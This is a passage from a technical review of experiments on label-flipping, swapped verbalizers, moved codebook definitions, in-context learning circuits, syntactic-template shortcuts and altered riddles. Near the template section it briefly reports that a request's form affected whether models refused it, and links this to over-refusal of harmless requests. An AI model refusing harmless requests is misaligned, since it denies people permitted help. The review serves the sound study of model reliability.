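The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the usual label 83.4% of the time with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. With eight, it followed the flipped labels more often than not, and the share of usual labels was still falling. On the longer film reviews in IMDB, Mistral's share fell to 37.0%. Following flipped labels is clearly difficult for small models, but these figures don't show that they can't do it, especially as Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations in two-label tasks.

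The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the usual label less often than the instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks. This agrees with the earlier PaLM result on the effect of instruction tuning.

Another problem is that the prompt tells the model, before the demonstrations, to classify the sentiment of the review "as POS or NEG", even when the labels are flipped. This instruction calls for the usual labels and the few examples contradict it, so a model that doesn't flip may just be following the instruction. A fairer prompt would ask the model to label the last item in the same way as the examples, without naming the task.

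A low score on the usual labels isn't always evidence that the model is following the flipped ones. On a paraphrase task, Llama 3.2 3B gave the usual label for only 34.8% of items after flipped demonstrations, but it gave the usual label for only 42.9% after correct ones, so it was failing the task in both cases. A tester should always run the task with correct demonstrations for comparison.

### Telling the model to swap the words

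An explicit instruction avoids the conflict in Krishna Kumar's prompt, and the model doesn't have to infer anything from examples. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models which word to output for each class in nine two-label datasets. (A verbalizer is a mapping from classes to label words.) They used three groups of words:

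- natural words, such as "positive", "1" or "yes" for a favourable review;
- neutral words, such as "foo" and "bar" or "lake" and "river", in both directions;
- unnatural words, which are the natural ones swapped.

They tested four families of instruction-tuned models: Flan-T5, OPT-IML, Vicuna and OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4. They used 100 items for each dataset and mapping, and gave the models no demonstrations.

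The strongest OpenAI models did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. With unnatural words, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points for ChatGPT and 15.7 for GPT-4. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below 50%, so they mostly followed the words' usual meanings. For the largest model in each family, swapping "1" and "0" hurt performance least, swapping "yes" and "no" hurt it more, and swapping the datasets' own label names, such as "entailment" and "contradiction", hurt it most.

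With those swapped names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged little more than 50% accuracy, which Li, Yan and colleagues compare to random guessing. The average was close to 50% because the models followed the swapped names almost perfectly on some datasets and hardly at all on others. On SST-2, swapping the names raised ChatGPT's accuracy by one point and lowered GPT-4's by five, so both models followed the instruction. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment or contradiction, their accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points.

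GPT-4's near-zero score on inference with swapped labels probably comes from a strong link between the task and the words "entailment" and "contradiction", which is the task–label part of a task–feature–label correlation. Li, Yan and colleagues suggest that inference requires more reasoning than sentiment does, but this is at best part of the explanation. If the inference were too hard for GPT-4, it would make errors in both directions and score around 50%. To score close to zero, it must have identified the relation between the sentences correctly and then output the usual word for it. Its good results with neutral words also suggest that it could follow an instruction of this form. The kind of task can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4 handled the swap on two paraphrase datasets, while ChatGPT did so on only one of them.

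Asking the models to think step by step brought both above chance, mainly by improving their results on inference. It did little for sentiment, where ChatGPT got slightly worse. Demonstrations of the swapped labels helped GPT-4 more. Adding four to the instruction raised a later version of the model from 58.4% to 88.4%, close to its 91.7% with ordinary labels, but raised ChatGPT only from 52.1% to 56.4%. GPT-4 could therefore use the new mapping but often didn't when it had only the instruction.

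### Moving the definitions

People who use language models to classify texts often supply a codebook, a list of labels with written definitions. They need to know whether the model applies these definitions or relies on the label names. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, tested this by attaching every definition to a different label. They used news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos.

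An answer can match the new definition, the original label or neither. The Mistral figures below are averages over ten rearrangements with 1,000 documents per dataset, and the Llama figures come from one rearrangement with 200 documents.

| Model and dataset | New definition | Original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B, political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
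| Mistral 7B, manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, political violence | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0% |

Both models kept the original label more often than they followed the new definition, but they did not ignore the definitions entirely. With the original codebook, Mistral had an F1 score of 0.64 on protests and 0.55 on political violence. Its 55.8% on protests under the changed definitions is not far below its normal level, which suggests that the definitions had little influence. On political violence, the changed definitions greatly reduced Mistral's agreement with the original labels, but it still did not often follow the new definitions.

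When all the definitions had moved but the demonstrations kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 score against the new mapping was about 0.02 on each dataset. Relabelling the demonstrations to match the new definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. This is weak evidence that the model had begun to apply the definitions, because the demonstrations were the training texts most similar to the item, and copying their most common label would often give the right answer. In the experiments with ordinary labels, Mishra and colleagues found that simple voting among these similar texts accounted for 74% to 93% of the benefit of demonstrations on two of the datasets.

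A model may also fail to follow a changed definition because it can't use definitions at all. A tester can check this by removing the label names and showing only the definitions. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) did this with LAYA, a family of specialised models that choose between described options. One LAYA model scored 0.14 when the labels contradicted their definitions and 0.81 when it received the definitions alone. The paper also added labels to the input of VON, a separately trained system that normally receives only definitions. VON scored 0.85 when the labels matched the definitions and 0.23 when they contradicted them. The models' weights stayed the same in both tests, so the label text in the input must have caused the failure.

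The same weakness appears in speech classification. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) permuted the label definitions for a model that takes spoken input. The model kept only 17% of its original score before instruction tuning and 21% after.

Models don't always resist new meanings. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat* (2026), when the prompt gave a word an unusual meaning, models used that meaning in 75% of their translations. The share dropped to 57% when the prompt said that the word "may mean" this instead of "means" it. The result doesn't carry over directly to classification, where the redefined word is the answer, but it shows that a definition should be worded firmly, because weak wording makes the model more likely to keep the usual meaning.

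There seem to be no published flipped-label results, for any of the three versions of the test, on current frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The GPT-4 results come from early versions of the model, and the newest test of changed definitions covers only open-weight models. Later models may well follow an explicit swap on every dataset, but someone would have to test them.

### Combining flipped labels with conflict cases

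None of these experiments varies a surface feature such as word overlap, so they can show that a model relies on a label's usual meaning but not that it uses a shortcut. Combining the explicit instruction with paired tests can show more. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer "No" if the first sentence entails the second and "Yes" if it does not. Take the pair from the opening example, in which both hypotheses have complete word overlap with the premise:

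| What the model does | "The judges supported the manager" (entailed) | "The lawyers supported the manager" (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and follows the new mapping | No | Yes |
| Does the task and keeps the usual meaning | Yes | No |
| Treats overlap as entailment and follows the new mapping | No | No |
| Treats overlap as entailment and keeps the usual meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Links overlap directly to the word "Yes" | Yes | Yes |

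With ordinary labels, all three kinds of shortcut produce "Yes" for both items. Flipping the labels distinguishes a model that judges entailment by overlap and then translates its verdict into the new label. The tester needs low-overlap items to distinguish the last two rows. If the model follows the new mapping on those items but answers "Yes" whenever overlap is high, a direct link between overlap and the word "Yes" is more likely. The low-overlap items also reveal a general bias toward "Yes" or "No", which could produce the same pairs of answers.

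The remedy depends on whether the model links overlap to the word "Yes" or to entailment itself. Replacing "Yes" with a symbol can break the link to the word, but a model that treats overlap as entailment would make the same error with any label.

The test works only if the model can follow the new mapping at all, so it should begin with easy items that have low overlap. If the model fails on these, a few flipped demonstrations may help, as they did for GPT-4. The demonstrations should also have low overlap, or they could teach the model about the feature being tested.

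## How label words and demonstrations combine inside the model

When a prompt reassigns the label words, the words' usual meanings and the demonstrations favour different answers. Researchers first separated these two influences by altering the demonstrations and measuring accuracy. Later work looked for the parts of the model responsible for each influence.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

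In their random-label experiment, Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They scored each in two ways and counted the results as 12 models. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the experiment covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by 5 points or less for nearly every model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

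Other changes hurt performance more. When the models scored each label directly, using random English words as labels lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. The demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by showing which labels were possible and what kind of text to expect.

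Random labels are a mild test, though, because they remove evidence about the mapping from inputs to labels without giving false evidence, and in a two-label task about half of them are still correct. When every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification. MetaICL, which had extra training on many tasks presented as demonstrations, lost less than 1 point with random labels. Min and colleagues suspect that such training encourages a model to use simple aspects of a prompt, such as its format, and to ignore the mapping.

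The terms "task recognition" and "task learning" come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Under pure task recognition, the answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the demonstrations, but not on how they are paired:

$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

Pan and colleagues used three kinds of demonstration to separate the two:

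| Labels in the demonstrations | Can the model recognise the task from its labels? | Can it learn the mapping? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Yes | No |
| Abstract (numbers, letters or symbols), with no task description | No | Yes |

"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context: Disentangling Task Recognition and Task Learning" tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and with any number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as with correct labels.

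The rise was slower for inference than for sentiment, which is another reason an inference test with symbolic labels can fail. Pan and colleagues reassigned the abstract labels at random for every test item, because even "0" is associated with "negative". They also concede that task learning may be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the demonstrated pattern to a concept it has already learned.

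Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that labels can matter a great deal. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When Liu labelled the demonstrations with five nonsense words instead, the four models tested gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as the full list of possible answers. This isn't clearly a mistake, since a person who had seen only "foo" and "vex" probably wouldn't answer "dog" either. But testers should make sure every label appears in the demonstrations.

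### How a model adds up its evidence

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the prompt, and every layer adds something to it. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's state. Components called MLPs process each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary to produce a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

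Because the components only add to the state, the final state is a sum:

$$h=h_0+\sum_i a_i+\sum_l m_l,$$

where $h_0$ is the starting state, $a_i$ the output of head $i$ and $m_l$ that of the MLP in layer $l$. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit of label $y$ is $w_y\cdot h$, where $w_y$ is the vector for that label, so head $i$ contributes $w_y\cdot a_i$. The difference between two labels' logits is the log-odds that calibration corrects.

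The best-known attention head is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If every demonstration ends in "Label:" and a label word, induction heads can copy the earlier labels. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that copying can't be the whole explanation, because it would always fail when the correct label was missing from the demonstrations. Copying alone also doesn't determine which earlier label is right.

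### Heads for the label set and heads for the right label

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, gave every head two scores. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors, and $y^*$ the correct label. For a head with output $a$, the scores are

$$\text{recognition}=\lVert\Pi a\rVert,\qquad
\text{learning}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\;a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_{y'})}{\lVert\Pi a\rVert}.$$

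A head's recognition score measures how much of its output relates to the label words, and its learning score measures how far that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is correct. A head with output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of 4.24 but a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head with output (1, −1, 4) scores 1.41 on both measures, which is the highest learning score possible for that recognition score.

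The recognition score is a length, so it has no sign, and a head that lowered both labels would score as highly as one that raised them. The scores alone don't show what a head does, so Yang and colleagues also removed the top-scoring heads.

Their main tests used Llama 3 8B with eight demonstrations on seven datasets, three of them for inference. They removed the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 of 1,024. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were label words fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points but accuracy fell by about 30, because the model usually still answered with a label word but often chose the wrong one.

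Yang and colleagues got matching results when they changed the prompt. Removing the learning heads had little effect after they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts so that there was no mapping to learn. Removing the heads for the original label words also had little effect once they replaced the labels with numbers.

They also added the heads' outputs to prompts that had no demonstrations. The recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, and the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more on a task with no fixed set of labels, which was to write a short film review with a given sentiment.

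The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets. In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on film reviews reduced accuracy on two inference datasets to close to zero. The learning heads varied much more.

Yang and colleagues use Pan and colleagues' terms "recognition" and "learning" in a different sense. For Pan and colleagues, recognition includes applying knowledge of the task from pretraining, so it can produce the right label. For Yang and colleagues, recognition only makes the label words more likely as a group, and any preference for the right one counts as learning, even if it comes from the usual meaning of the words. This explains the otherwise odd result that the learning heads sit in earlier layers than the recognition heads, because the model favours the right label over the wrong one before it favours either over unrelated words.

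With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the words' usual meaning support the same answer, so a high learning score doesn't show which of them a head relies on.

### Looking up a matching demonstration

Andrew Gao and William Gao separated the two sources in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts listed up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ended with a new sentence and an arrow. For instance, complaints might have the label "bar" and happy remarks the label "foo". They describe how the model answers as a sequence of steps:

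1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label token after it. That token's state then holds both the label and the class of the preceding sentence.
2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this work.
3. About ninety heads in later layers compare that class with the stored ones and copy the labels from the demonstrations that match.
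4. About two dozen heads lower the logit of whichever label came last. This offsets a lean towards recent demonstrations in the heads that do the look-up.
5. Heads and MLPs in the last layers turn much of the copied information into logits.

To test these steps, they built pairs of prompts that differed in one place, moved internal values from one prompt to the other, and measured the change in the margin. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

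In Qwen3-4B, replacing a demonstration sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Of that drop, 2.35 nats came through the part of the label tokens' state that the look-up heads match against. Replacing the sentence with a different one from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The label token therefore seems to store the class, and little else about the sentence affects the answer.

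No single look-up head is essential. Removing 20 of them together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. Removing the 24 suppressing heads nearly tripled the margin but biased the model's predictions towards the last label in the prompt.

The look-up can also fail to switch on. If $n$ of $N$ demonstrations match the new sentence, the share of a head's attention that goes to them is roughly

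$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+c},$$

where $L$ is the strength of a match and $c$ is the weight of everything else, including the first token of the prompt, where these heads put their unused attention. With the invented values $n=6$, $N=12$, $L=2$ and $c=30$, the share is 55%. With $c=160$ it is 21%. Gao and Gao found that $c$ is high until some label in the prompt has appeared twice. With one demonstration per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time. This rose to between 60% and 80% with two per class and to 96% with six. A symbolic-label test with a single demonstration per class could therefore fail simply because the look-up is off, although this switch was much weaker in Llama.

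The formula fitted most heads on prompts with twelve demonstrations but overestimated their attention on prompts with eighteen. A head's total attention to matching demonstrations stayed roughly constant, so adding more only split that attention among more of them. The first list of heads was also incomplete. When Gao and Gao kept 79 identified heads and the last MLPs and switched off all other heads at the final arrow, about 60% of the margin remained. They later extended the list to 189 heads.

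### Two pulls on the answer

Gao and Gao then used real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", and ran each prompt again with the two words exchanged. In both versions, the correct label is the one the demonstrations call for. If $M_u$ is the margin with the usual labels and $M_f$ the margin with flipped ones, then

$$R=\frac{M_u+M_f}{2},\qquad P=\frac{M_u-M_f}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. For Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 5.40 with the usual labels and 0.35 with flipped labels, which gives $R=2.87$ and $P=2.52$. $R$ and $P$ add up with the usual labels, giving odds of about 220 to 1 for the correct label, but nearly cancel with flipped labels, where the odds for the label that follows the demonstrations are 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 59%. The other two models gave similar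 values.

This explains how flipped labels can leave a small model close to chance even when it understands both the sentence and the demonstrations. It doesn't mean every near-chance score has this cause, as GPT-4's uneven results with swapped labels show.

Any two margins can be split this way, so the split alone does not prove that there are two mechanisms. Switching off parts of the model gives better evidence. In Qwen3-4B, the 189 identified heads, together with the last MLPs, preserved nearly all of $R$. Removing the other MLPs caused a loss of 3.8 nats when the labels were real words and 1.1 nats when they were symbols, which suggests that much of the words' meaning enters through components other than those heads.

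The two pulls aren't fully independent, though. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, there should be no $P$, so the margin should equal $R$, which is 2.87 nats. It was only 1.62. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than an arbitrary string. Replacing label words with symbols therefore removes the pull of their meaning and weakens the pull of the demonstrations. That may be one reason ChatGPT needed so many demonstrations in Sun and colleagues' symbolic-label ablation.

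The same measurements on four sizes of Qwen3 show how the balance shifts:

| Model | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, usual words | Margin, flipped words | $R$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. Even the smallest model has look-up heads and suppressing heads. This suggests that following flipped labels comes from a change in the balance between parts that small models already have, rather than from an ability that appears suddenly in large models. It is not known whether the trend continues in models a hundred times larger.

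Post-training strengthened both pulls. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, $R$ was 7.30 and $P$ was 6.75, about 2.5 times the base model's values, and the same 189 heads accounted for most of $R$. Gao and Gao had expected only $P$ to grow. The increase in both also differs from the earlier PaLM results, in which instruction tuning mainly increased reliance on the words' usual meaning. Their result comes from a single model, so it can't show whether post-training generally favours one pull over the other.

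### Where an overlap shortcut could enter

Neither study tested the word-overlap shortcut, and Yang and colleagues reported no separate results for high-overlap inference items. Still, the split suggests two places where the shortcut could act.

Overlap could influence the model's answer through the label words if training has linked overlap to "Yes". This effect doesn't require demonstrations, so it could produce the label gaps that Sun and colleagues found in prompts without them. Replacing "Yes" with a symbol would remove the effect.

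The shortcut could also act through the look-up. If the model stored "high overlap" at a label token instead of "entailed", it would later copy whichever label most of the high-overlap demonstrations had, even if that label was "A4". This requires the model to represent overlap internally. Gao and Gao found that demonstrations never taught the models a class they didn't already represent, such as one based on the third letter of a word.

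Sun and colleagues' ablation would not have detected the look-up route. Their HANS demonstrations all had complete overlap and were split between the two labels, so a look-up by overlap would have matched both symbols about equally often and produced no gap. In ordinary inference data, high overlap usually goes with entailment, so demonstrations from that data could bring the shortcut back even with symbols as labels. A tester can run the symbolic prompt with both kinds of demonstration to check. A gap that appears only with the ordinary ones would point to the look-up.

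If token probabilities are available, the tester can also calculate $R$ and $P$ for the conflict cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average margin on non-entailed items with high overlap is −0.5 with the usual labels and 1.9 with flipped ones. Then $R=0.7$ and $P=-1.2$, so the demonstrations make the correct answer more likely, while the label words make the wrong one more likely. A negative $R$ would instead suggest that the look-up is at fault. A general preference for "Yes" would also make $P$ negative here, so the tester needs to compare these figures with those for non-entailed items with low overlap.

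In the ablation's longest prompts, ChatGPT's label gap nearly disappeared with "Yes" and "No" alone but persisted when the prompt also contained the instruction. Gao and Gao's prompts contained no instruction or question, so the circuit doesn't explain this difference.

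## Testing whether the form of a question decides the answer

In the ablation on ChatGPT, the instruction was the question "Do these sentences show entailment?" The words of such a question reveal the task, and its grammar may too. If most questions with a certain sentence pattern belong to one subject, a model may learn to use the pattern to identify the task.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this possibility using syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. According to MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, a model that sees many such sentences in training may associate the template with questions about countries. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" both to "Where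 is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

They call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive in a subject area, or domain, $d$ when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, such a template also predicts the domain:

$$\frac{P(d\mid\tau)}{P(d)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid d)}{P(\tau)}.$$

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 questions, 1,000 are about countries, and the template occurs in 300 of these and 100 of the others. The template therefore appears in 30% of country questions and 4% of all questions, so it is 7.5 times as common among country questions. The probability that a question is about countries is 10% overall and 75% if it has the template.

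The nonsense question is weak evidence on its own because it still contains "Paris", which a model may link with France regardless of the rest of the sentence. A tester could check this by scrambling the words to remove the template too. Nonsense also has no correct answer, so "France" isn't clearly a mistake. "How is Paris governed?" would be a better conflict case, because it has the same template but asks for something else. If a model answered "France" to that but answered "Who governs Paris?" correctly, the template would be a likely cause.

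### Five wordings of one question

Shaib and colleagues compare five wordings:

| Wording | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | original | original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | original | original |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | original | changed |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | original | none |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | different | original |

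To test whether models can learn to rely on templates, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact connects two things by a relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each relation had its own template, which did not name the relation. For example, the template for countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, and the model had to supply the country. The in-domain test put each fact in its own relation's template, while the cross-domain test put it in the template of a relation from another domain, such as a country fact in the template for genres.

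These are the percentages of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions, first in-domain and then cross-domain:

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Nonsense | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

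With the wrong template, accuracy fell by 37 to 54 points on the first three wordings. The base models showed the same pattern, so earlier instruction tuning had neither caused nor prevented it. Larger models handled in-domain paraphrases better but were just as vulnerable to a template from another domain.

The low scores on nonsense don't fit the explanation of the Paris example. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to produce the answer, nonsense that followed the right template should have worked almost as well as the exact wording. It worked for at most 24% of the facts, so the models also needed some familiar or sensible words.

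Some of the antonym sentences hardly changed the meaning, so the high scores on antonyms are weaker evidence than they seem that the models ignored meaning. In the one for countries, the place is perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" from the country, and lacking a detachment is much the same as having a connection.

The cross-domain results have a more basic problem, which is that the sentences did not name the relation, so the template was the best clue to which relation the model should complete. In one test, the correct completion of a sentence about Catalonia was "Spain", but the sentence used the template that training had reserved for saying what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", which is sensible given how the template was used in training. The experiment shows that models readily use form as a task cue when little else identifies the task, but not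 that form overrides a clearly worded question.

### A test for finished models

Shaib and colleagues also propose a test for models that are already trained:

1. Collect templates from the instructions in a dataset that the model probably saw in training.
2. Combine every item with every template, and write the other four wordings of each template.
3. Run the exact wordings. For each item, count the templates that led to a correct answer as in-domain and the others as cross-domain, then compare the remaining wordings between the two groups.

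They discard items that the model gets right with every template, since these have no cross-domain group. The pattern of scores should then distinguish several explanations:

| What the model relies on | Synonyms, in-domain | Antonyms and nonsense, in-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the instruction | high | low | same as in-domain |
| Memory of the item | high | high | high |
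| Particular words in the instruction | high | low | low |
| The template | high | high | low |

The main results come from two datasets in FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data. Sentiment140 contains tweets labelled by sentiment, and e-SNLI contains inference items with explanations. The figures are again percentages correct, in-domain and then cross-domain:

| Model | Sentiment140: synonym | Antonym | Nonsense | e-SNLI: synonym | Antonym | Nonsense |
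|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 |

Shaib and colleagues concluded that OLMo 2 and both GPT-4o models rely on templates. They also found that the form of a request affected whether a model refused it. This problem is related to over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests.

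The third step undermines this conclusion. A synonym version is nearly a copy of the exact version, so a model will often get both right or both wrong. Sorting by results on the exact version therefore puts the likely successes in one group and the likely failures in the other, even if domains have no effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 60 of 100 exact prompts right. It then gets the synonym version right for 50 of those 60 and for 10 of the other 40. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the "in-domain" score is 83% and the "cross-domain" score is 25%. In general, let $E$ and $S$ be 1 when the exact and synonym versions are right and 0 otherwise. If both versions have the same overall accuracy, the gap is simply the correlation between them:

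$$P(S=1\mid E=1)-P(S=1\mid E=0)=\operatorname{corr}(E,S).$$

OLMo's 37-point gap on Sentiment140 could therefore mean only that similar prompts tend to get the same result. This would also explain why the gap shrinks to 13 points for antonyms and 1 point for nonsense, which resemble the original less. In the example that Shaib and colleagues give for this step, all five templates come from training, so "cross-domain" can just mean "a template the model failed with".

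A tester can avoid the problem by deciding which templates belong to which domain before running the model. This is possible for OLMo 2 because its instruction-tuning data are public. When the training data are not public, the tester can group the templates using one set of items and measure the gap on another.

Even if we accept the sorting, OLMo's results on Sentiment140 fit reliance on particular words better than reliance on templates. Its in-domain scores are high for synonyms but low for antonyms and nonsense. This matters because OLMo is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets, which is why Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative.

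On e-SNLI, GPT-4o scored twice as high with nonsense as with synonyms, which none of the four explanations would lead us to expect. One possible reason is that the model could still identify the task from the two sentences and the label words, as it may have done in the ablation. The scoring may also have contributed, because any response containing the correct label word counted as correct.

Some groups of prompts were probably very small. On Sentiment140, all of Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth, and all of GPT-4o mini's are multiples of one eighth. If the groups had six and eight prompts, a single answer would change a score by about 17 or 12.5 points. The study also did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and may be more likely to detect that an instruction makes no sense.

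### Riddles without the trick

A question's form can also suggest what kind of answer to look for. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over. As with the car-wash question, the familiar form suggests a different answer from the one the details require.

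Nine models answered each item ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had treated the question as a trick question.

The models differed greatly. The last column of this table gives the share of the real riddles that each model could complete nearly word for word from the opening:

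| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

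After adjusting for differences between riddles, Fascendini and colleagues estimate accuracy on the altered riddles at 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on the altered riddles but would have ranked first on a test with only real ones, so paired scoring matters here too.

The comparison between people and models is not entirely even. Each person answered three real and three altered riddles in one session, so they could notice that some had no trick, while the models received each riddle separately. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but did not apply this rule to the models.

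A few of the altered riddles are also debatable. In one, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each, and the answer key requires four people. But three people, a grandfather, father and son, could also have one each, with a fish left over. Such riddles may account for some of the models' errors, but they probably don't explain why half of all answers were wrong, especially since people did well on the same set.

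### Recognising a riddle and remembering its answer

A model can fail an altered riddle because it recognises the form and looks for a trick, or because it remembers the published answer to the original. Only the first is a shortcut based on form.

To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). For each additional standard deviation of recall, the odds of solving the real riddle were 1.43 times as high, but the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high, equivalent to a drop in accuracy from 50% to about 43%.

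Memorization therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but it can't easily explain all of them. Qwen3.5 could recite only one of the 30 riddles and still got half of the altered ones wrong. Being able to recite a riddle also doesn't make the error inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number but differed by 51 points on the altered versions.

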